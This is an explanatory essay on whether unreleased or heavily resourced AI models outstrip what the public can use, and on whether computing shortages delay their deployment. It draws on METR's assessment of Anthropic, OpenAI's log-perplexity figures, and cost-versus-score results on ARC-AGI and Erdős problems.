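# How far AI capability exceeds what the public can use, and whether computing limits delay its wide deployment

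## The claim and the premises it rests on

The strongest AI models are not always available to the public, and serving any model to millions of people takes chips, electric power and buildings. Some forecasters and laboratory insiders think AI can already do a good deal more than customers get to see, and that the shortage of computing will decide when customers get it. In August 2025, for example, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists at a dinner that the company had better models, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

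That remark holds in general only if many premises are true. Checking it starts with what chips do when a model answers a question.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a formula for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the weights. Computers split a huge body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems or following instructions. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the developer can copy them onto as many machines as it has.

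Running a finished model is called inference, or serving. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides this work into two stages. The chips first process the whole prompt in parallel and store the intermediate results. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, with each new token drawing on everything before it. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for any one token. That makes 64 billion operations per token, not counting the work of looking back over the earlier text, and a 750-word answer takes a thousand tokens. The chips must also fetch the weights from memory repeatedly. Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes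 as long as the slower of the two tasks, calculating or fetching. Chips can work on many requests at once, but the number is limited, so each answer uses capacity that is then unavailable to other customers.

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, and the model's weights don't fix the amount. A model might answer a question directly in 500 tokens. If it instead reasoned for 50,000 tokens on each of twenty attempts, and someone kept the best result, it would write a million tokens. That is 2,000 times as many, and the chip time would cost at least 2,000 times as much. Agents, which are models inside software that lets them carry out long jobs unattended, use a great deal of test-time compute. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), estimates that a software engineer running several agents can easily use more tokens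 in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year.

### Three meanings of "capability ceiling"

Some people who say that AI can do more than the public sees are referring to unreleased models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined progress at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders depend on the developer for this kind of evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

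Others mean what any existing model, released or not, can do when somebody spends far more on each task. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who reckons that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than ordinary users. The figure is offhand, and a company's total use is not its use per task. The idea that more computing per task improves results is older than chatbots that reason. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* relays a report of a conference talk in which the researcher Noam Brown said that twenty seconds of thinking in a hand improved a poker program's play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

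A third usage covers what present methods could yield if developers scaled them further. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* uses this sense when it examines whether training compute can keep growing about fourfold a year. Its answer is a forecast about models that do not exist, and such forecasts do not set an upper limit on what existing models can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a projection in which a billion-dollar version of a model would achieve a pass rate of only about 80 per cent on a test, and a trillion-dollar version would achieve 90 per cent. Users had already beaten both figures by applying existing models more inventively.

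Only the first two meanings describe something that anyone can measure now. Together they define the capability ceiling: the best result obtainable today from any existing model, released or not, with the best known methods and any budget. Heavier use of a model requires more computing by definition, but an unreleased model may need no more computing to run than the one on sale, in which case a lack of chips does not explain why it is unreleased.

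### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case that computing limits delay the spread of stronger AI needs all of the following.

1. Some existing AI, whether an unreleased model or a released one run at great expense, can do substantially more than ordinary customers get.
2. That extra capability would be transformative.
3. Using it takes much more computing per task than customers' present use of AI.
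4. The supply of computing cannot grow fast enough to serve it widely any time soon.
5. Nothing else settles the date first, neither a cheaper version of the same capability nor an obstacle that has nothing to do with computing.

Writers on AI use "transformative" for anything from a second internet to runaway economic growth. That range is too broad for anyone to check the second premise, so a usable definition needs a number. Here, a capability is transformative if its use at least doubles, for a year or more, some yearly rate that people already track for a large economy or a whole field: growth in output per hour worked, new drugs approved, or losses to computer crime. Harm counts as well as benefit, but a record benchmark score does not. The factor of two is a choice, and someone else might prefer three. The definition leaves out how many people use the capability because a few hundred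 researchers in one company might double the pace of a field, and requiring millions of users would simply assume that wide deployment is necessary.

The second and third premises are also in tension. Needing more computing strengthens the case that chips delay a capability, but weakens the case that the capability changes much in the meantime. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* gives the extreme example of a system that beats human experts at technical work but costs a billion dollars to run on a day's tasks. Such a system cannot set off the explosion of capabilities that many people expect from AI.

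The claim also depends on which capability it refers to. Newman quotes Anton Leicht on Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first kept for its own staff and for outside cybersecurity work. Leicht argues that rising efficiency might make Mythos-level abilities very cheap within a year without making the successor to Mythos any cheaper than Mythos was. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe a similar pattern in training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The cost of reaching a given performance falls, so more developers can reach it, but each developer can also reach higher performance than before. If the claim refers to whatever capability is newest, most of the public will therefore be behind every year, and no evidence could count against it. The claim becomes testable when it refers to a fixed capability, such as what the best system could do in autumn 2026.

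"Supply" is also ambiguous, since it can mean one developer's chips or the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and that the leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing. So one developer can be short of chips while plenty are running elsewhere, and it may be able to rent them if its customers will pay enough. Building new capacity takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and putting the product to use.

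### When a limit binds

Chips can be scarce without delaying deployment. A limit is the binding constraint on a capability if loosening that limit alone would bring the capability to users sooner.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January. Enough chips to serve it will arrive on 1 April, and a safety review that must finish before release will end on 1 July. The model can be released only on the later of those two dates, so the review is the binding constraint. The company is short of chips for three months, but getting them in January would not bring the release forward, while ending the review on 1 May would bring it forward by two months. If the review had ended in March, chips would have been the binding constraint.

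The test needs care when one limit affects another. Safety testing uses chips, so extra chips might shorten the review, in which case the chip supply helps determine the date. Dates in real cases are also less clear than these. When Mythos went to a restricted group amid much talk of danger, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether that talk was a cover story for a shortage of computing. A model can be both risky to release and too expensive to serve, so showing that one is true does not show which kept customers waiting.

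### Capability overhang

Capability overhang is ability that released models already have but users do not yet exploit. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how a typical person uses them, and measures it by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same 20-dollar-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the median. Among active users of the paid business version, 14 per cent had never used reasoning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, defines the gap more loosely, as the difference between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from it. A firm that uses AI intensively and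 gains nothing would fall into that second gap but not into the overhang as defined here.

More chips would not help a subscriber who has never turned reasoning on, because that subscriber could already have the capability at no extra cost. Overhang differs in this way from the gaps in the first premise, where an outsider cannot buy an unreleased model and few users could afford to run a released one for 2,000 times as long.

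In practice, price makes rationing hard to distinguish from underuse. Willison (2026) quotes the analyst Benedict Evans, who notes that 90 per cent or more of ChatGPT's users do not pay, and that OpenAI's advertising project is partly meant to fund their access to its most powerful and expensive models. A free user who gets a weaker model because the stronger one costs too much to serve is being rationed, though this may look like underuse from outside. Closing the overhang would also take chips, because a median subscriber who began to work like one at the 95th percentile would need seven times as much reasoning.

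### Who defends the claim and who disputes it

Newman defends the part of the claim about supply. He argues that agents have pushed demand above what the chips can serve, so the short period in which almost anyone could use the best AI free or for 20 dollars a month is ending. Epoch AI also expects a shortage, since its proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing faster than the capacity to serve them. But it disagrees with the part about cheaper versions, because it thinks small, efficient models will quickly match today's best.

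Some who argue that the strongest models are out of public reach say little about chips. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes internal systems as considerably ahead of public ones, and explains that companies hold them back for safety testing and to keep useful research tools from competitors. That explanation gives a reason to believe the first premise and to doubt the fifth. The America First Policy Institute treats undisclosed models as a gap in national security policy, and put their lead over public models at only about two months in early 2026.

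In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders doubt that insiders know of much stronger models for long before release. They argue that competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing, although a company that felt safely ahead might stop doing so. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) presents a different objection, from a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, that extra computing adds less and less capability and that models with modest resources are approaching the best ones. If that is right, the public may not wait long for a cheap equivalent of the best models.

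Executives at OpenAI and Microsoft have meanwhile attributed the problem to users. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, followed Microsoft's Satya Nadella in saying that models can do far more than most people get out of them. This need not contradict Altman, who was talking about models that OpenAI had not released. The talk of overhang seems to Evans a way for OpenAI to avoid saying that it lacks a clear fit between its product and what people want.

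## How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones

The first premise of the argument is that some existing AI can do substantially more than the AI ordinary customers get. The simplest case is a model that a developer has finished training but has not released. Outsiders cannot test such models, and for years they had little evidence about them beyond rumours and occasional announcements. Then, within three weeks in November 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI published a series of its own internal scores. The two use different units, which do not convert neatly into each other.

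### Months, index points and log-perplexity

The most familiar measure is the number of months from the day a developer finishes training a model to the day customers can use it. It can be calculated from the two dates alone, without testing. But it is misleading if the model is never released. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment includes a 2022 model called "Unreleased 2022". By this measure, the public has been waiting about four years for it, although the models Anthropic sells today are almost certainly much better. It is more useful to count the months until any released model, perhaps a rival's, can do what the unreleased one could, but that requires test results for both. Months also don't reflect the pace of progress, and a four-month lead is twice as large a gap in capability when models improve twice as fast.

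The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, and the AECI is Anthropic's version of it. With such an index, a developer that has tested an unreleased model can state its lead in points before release. Few people have a feel for what a point means in practice, so analysts convert points into other measures. One is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the rise in ECI to estimate that the time horizon doubled 2.86 times between Opus 4.6, a released Claude model, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would put Mythos Preview at 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. The accuracy of this projection depends on how closely the index tracked task length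 in older models. Benchmarks also need answers that someone can check, so an index may rise faster than a model's usefulness at less clearly defined work.

Log-perplexity applies to an earlier stage of a model's life. The developer takes a base model, one that has not yet had the later rounds of training, and runs it on text that it has not seen before. For each token, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

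$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, then L is 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, or about 2.5, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. The measure needs no exam questions or graders. It does not capture gains from later training or test-time compute, and a developer cannot tell from it which tasks a model can do.

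### Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, and they published their assessment on 5 November. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's text, Anthropic provided measurements from the main stages of training, the computing used for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff, with particularly sensitive topics off limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR's estimates therefore rest largely on scores that Anthropic supplied.

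METR knew the three newest unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which draws on more than these scores, is also that progress has been "around twice" as fast, though its staff disagreed and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

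The unreleased models account for only part of this result. The system card that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 had already put the speed-up at about 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models. Those models must sit somewhat above the earlier trend line, since points on the line would not have changed its slope. However, the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi puts more weight on the pattern of the points. He writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

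The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR cautions that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which could explain the lower figure. A company that began slowly and then caught up would show a larger speed-up against its own past than against the whole field. METR adds that 1.9 might be too high because the index focuses on verifiable tasks. It might also be too low, because growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some of the growth rates that METR saw had recently risen further.

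METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It tentatively estimates that the company's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that use, instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic staff told METR that the models mostly help researchers and do not yet replace them. Even so, Anthropic can use its best models to build their successors before outsiders can buy those models, which tends to widen the gap between unreleased and released models.

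Anthropic's employees gave a far larger figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. People gave them with little thought, and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

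METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing for training or experiments would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is about developing models. A company can have enough chips to keep improving its models but too few to serve them to millions of customers.

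Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which is about a hundred pages long. METR says that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings anyway. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

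There are still reasons to take METR's word seriously. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. It was also willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. After comparing Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026 and so had a commercial reason to look strong, which is one more reason to treat the scores it supplied with some care.

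### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, set partly in log-perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step.

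The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, which Pachocki chose because the company relies most on the scores from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. The table converts the scores into perplexity, assuming, as is usual, that the logarithms are natural.

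| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Strong new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that OpenAI set to work on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing questions |
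| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that OpenAI cannot name in advance |

These small differences add up over a text. A model at 0.76 gives each token, on average, about 1.26 times the probability that a model at 0.99 gives it. Over a hundred tokens of code, the true text is therefore about ten billion times as likely under the model at 0.76. The score fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.15, nearly twice as much, from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. Reaching the window of 0.68 to 0.70 from there would take a further drop about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

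OpenAI's graph of log-perplexity includes a model that outsiders cannot use. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes a huge drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. This is unusually direct evidence for the first premise, because OpenAI tested its released and unreleased models on the same text. But the graph doesn't show how much that further gap matters to users. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, though they are almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, and log-perplexity reflects neither. The gap in capability between the released and internal models might therefore be smaller than it appears from their scores, if only the released one has had its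 full later training.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also have distorted the series. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a worry that the graph does not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 100 tokens and the new one cuts it into 90. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 did would have the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its score would be 1.01 instead of 0.91. If uncorrected, such a change would hide progress after GPT-4, and part of the flat stretch up to GPT-5.2 might be an artefact. It would not affect a comparison between two recent models with the same tokenizer. The problem is worse when comparing models from different companies, and Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score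 to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI also objects that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the curve's shape, long flat and then steep, comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. Every model was tested on the same text, so luck in the choice of text should partly cancel out when models are compared, but a bias that favours newer models would not. For example, if a newer model's training data happened to include more code in OpenAI's house style, it would predict the company's code better without being more capable elsewhere. Outsiders cannot rule this out while the test text stays private.

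Lower perplexity does not guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model that becomes more confident needs a matching rise in accuracy to achieve a lower perplexity. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two options. The first is right eight times and always gives its pick a probability of 0.7, so its log-perplexity is 0.53. The second is right nine times but always gives its pick a probability of 0.999, and its one confident mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.69, a worse score than the first model's despite its higher accuracy.

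Nobody knows how low the score can go either, because code contains choices that no reader could predict. Pachocki concedes this. The move from GPT-4 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only about a fifth if it were 0.20. Near the lowest possible score, a small gain might represent a large improvement in ability, so the last visible gap on OpenAI's graph could reflect a larger improvement than its size suggests.

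The log-perplexity series also does not show whether a developer improved its results with a larger model, which costs more to serve, or with better methods and data, which may not. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. That mix of causes does not show whether the next internal model would be expensive to offer to the public.

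### What the unreleased models did in mathematics

The most concrete examples of unreleased ability come from mathematics. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney of the AI policy institute IAPS, gives one from 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which it was not going to release to customers for months. Acharya and Delaney call such internal systems both America's greatest technological advantage and a neglected weakness, because they are the first to acquire skills that could help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. They also worry that a security failure in a model that helps build its successors would carry over into later models, and they want more outside oversight of these systems without exposing them to theft.

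The olympiad result is solid evidence of a gap in competition mathematics, but it doesn't show that the unreleased model was ahead in general. If that model was awkward at everything else, GPT-5 was the better choice for most customers, and a developer may well have such specialised models. A good result on a handful of problems may also owe a lot to the computing spent on each one, in which case part of the gap comes from the amount of computing used.

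By 2026 the problems had become much harder. OpenAI had been giving its models mathematics questions that no one had answered for more than a year. Pachocki writes that after the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Earlier models had less success with the same kind of question, so the switch resembles a crude experiment. But it does not show that better prediction made the difference, because the new model could also have differed in its later training or had more time to think.

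Pachocki also says that "transformative" capabilities have emerged below 0.8 in both cybersecurity and mathematics. He uses the word more loosely than the definition given earlier, which requires that some yearly rate for a whole field at least double. A run of solved problems in mathematics might meet that definition if it continued for a year and other mathematicians accepted the proofs.

Unlike Olympiad problems, open problems have no known solutions or official marking scheme, so mathematicians have to check a proposed proof line by line, or its authors have to write it in a formal language that a computer program can verify. Once a company publishes a proof, outsiders can check it without access to the model that wrote it, but they cannot check a private index score or a loss on private code. They would still depend on the company to learn how many problems the model had failed on, how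 much human help it had, and what the attempts cost.

The next model's abilities are still unpredictable. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for the right ones. So even after finishing a model, a developer may not know for some time how far ahead of its released products the model is.

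### Whether competition keeps the gap short

Buck and Anders of Redwood Research doubt that insiders stay far ahead of the public for long, because competition pushes developers to release their best models. A developer with an unreleased model much better than its products could take first place in every public ranking by releasing it. Its rivals have the same incentive, and a developer that waits risks launching a model that has already fallen behind.

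Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and had still not released it three to just over four months later, when METR published on 5 November. By that date, Model 3 had been unreleased for one to three months and Model 4 for about two months at most. None of these waits had ended, so the full delays are at least this long. But a list of unreleased models exaggerates the typical delay, because it omits any model that Anthropic trained and released quickly in the same period. Acharya and Delaney expected the release of OpenAI's olympiad model to take months, which fits the same range. These cases are compatible with a gap of a few months and are some evidence against the idea that companies release a model within weeks of finishing it.

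Other estimates are similar in size. The America First Policy Institute put the lead of undisclosed models at about two months in early 2026, and some people who follow the laboratories assume about six. The waits at Anthropic are more recent and longer, but they do not establish that the gap is widening, because the estimates cover different companies and do not all measure from the same starting point.

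Competition can also delay a model's release. The argument for quick release assumes that selling a model is the most valuable thing a developer can do with it. If METR is right that AI use produces most of Anthropic's speed-up, a strong model is also valuable inside the company, where it helps build the next one and rivals cannot study it. McCandlish's reasons for the redactions suggest that Anthropic takes this advantage seriously. A company can act on both motives, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 when it kept releasing new products but held back the model that was best at one particular thing.

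In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. The gap between unreleased and released models would narrow if developers trained new models more slowly but released them on the old schedule, and widen if they kept training at the same pace and only released more slowly.

A four-month lead also represents more progress than it used to. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, it equals about seven and a half months of progress at the rate before October 2025, with a range of six to eleven months based on METR's confidence interval. But the wait for a particular model overstates the public's disadvantage, because better products can arrive in the meantime. Anthropic's customers got Opus 5.5 while Model 2 was still unreleased. Model 2's lead at that point depends on how good Opus 5.5 was, so it can't be determined from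 the date Model 2 finished training alone.

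## How much more a model does when more computing is spent on each task

Customers can also miss some of what a released model can do if they can't afford to run it for long enough. This gap is easier to measure than how far unreleased models are ahead, because outsiders can buy the extra computing and publish the results and what they cost.

### Longer runs, more runs and better software

The simplest way to use more computing on a task is to let a model write more reasoning before it answers. Developers often offer this as a setting with levels from "low" to "max". With longer reasoning, the model can try an approach, find an error and start again. An agent can also run code or search files between stretches of reasoning, so one run may last for days.

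Another way to use more computing on a task is to run the model on it many times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Something must then choose among the results, such as software tests, a proof checker, a vote or a second model. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes serial use of computing, in one long run, from parallel use, in several short runs. A long run gives an agent time to recover from mistakes, while several short runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

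Several copies of a model can also work together, with one copy dividing up the job and the others, called subagents, reporting back to it. There is little evidence that this adds ability. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites an earlier test on open conjectures about integer sequences, in which an agent that could delegate to subagents solved no more conjectures than a basic agent. Adamczewski and Bloom kept the feature in their own agent in case future models use it better.

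Finally, the software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, determines which tools the model has and what text it receives at each step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job soon exceeds the limit. The harness can then delete the oldest text, or have the model write a summary and continue from that, which is called compaction. Designing the harness is part of elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, surrounding software and further training. Better elicitation can raise a model's score with the same amount of computing, and sometimes with less.

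### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success 18 per cent of the time, and a hundred attempts 87 per cent of the time. By this arithmetic, anyone with a hundred times the budget could make a nearly useless model reliable.

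The formula is correct for a single problem with a known p. The mistake is to apply it to an average over many problems. If problem i has its own probability p_i, the expected share of n problems solved within k attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

When a model makes more than one attempt at each problem, the share it solves at least once is always lower than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives for n attempts and an average success rate p, unless all the problems are equally hard. Suppose the average success rate on a hundred problems is 2 per cent. If each problem has a 2 per cent chance of being solved, a hundred attempts at each will solve about 87 of them. If the model always solves two and never solves the other 98, a hundred attempts will still solve only two. Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots, so real results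 fall between these extremes. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. Together the runs solved eight different problems, compared with the eleven or so expected if every problem had an equal and independent chance of being solved in each run.

The formula also counts a success even if nobody can identify it. If one of fifty answers is right and the user picks at random, the chance of picking it is only 2 per cent, so the extra attempts have not helped. An imperfect checker helps less than one might expect. If it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and p is 2 per cent, the first answer it accepts has only a 29 per cent chance of being right, however many attempts the user makes.

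In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI and two universities let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. The 9-point figure is generous because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of their tests. They fell most on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

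### Twelve points for 172 times the computing

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, try an early, unreleased version of its o3 model. The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small grid puzzles whose rules must be inferred from a few examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), this "o3-preview" scored 75.7 per cent on 100 private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The token totals work out at about 56,000 per sample in both runs, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

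BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that ARC Prize first put the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 per task and later at possibly $30,000. Since December 2025, ARC Prize's table has used the price of a related model, o3-pro, which gives $26 per task for the small run and $4,560 for the large one. Both figures are approximations because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. On these figures, OpenAI's extra 1,018 samples per task cost about $453,000 in total and solved about twelve more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each, compared with the $5 or so per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

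Extra attempts also need a suitable model. ARC Prize argues that no amount of computing would have got such scores from GPT-4. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not say how much that helped. Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per task, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That beat o3-preview's score with 1,024 samples, at less than an eight-thousandth of the price per task.

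### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark tests models on problems with no known answers, unlike the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It contains 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, from the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from among the hardest and most interesting. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. This is close to ideal for repeated attempts because the checker accepts practically no wrong answers.

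Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The score depended on the spending limit. A pricing error let Astra's attempts run to about $550, and it solved a third conjecture at $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the official score.

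They then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74, on colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
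| No. 548, on trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, each tried two to five times | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved two conjectures on every attempt, so one attempt at each was enough. Three others were at the edge of its ability, and the extra spending made the difference for those. It failed to solve 56 others. If every attempt at those had a 2 per cent chance of success, all 172 attempts would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. If the chance were 0.5 per cent, they would all fail about 42 per cent of the time, so more attempts might still solve a few. But attempts cost about $1,000 each on average, so with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, each new solution would cost around $200,000.

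The fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost eleven times as much and solved two and a half times as many conjectures. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of extra spending, because some of the money went on solving conjecture 74 repeatedly. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that these attempts were unsystematic and would like to see the effect of budget measured properly.

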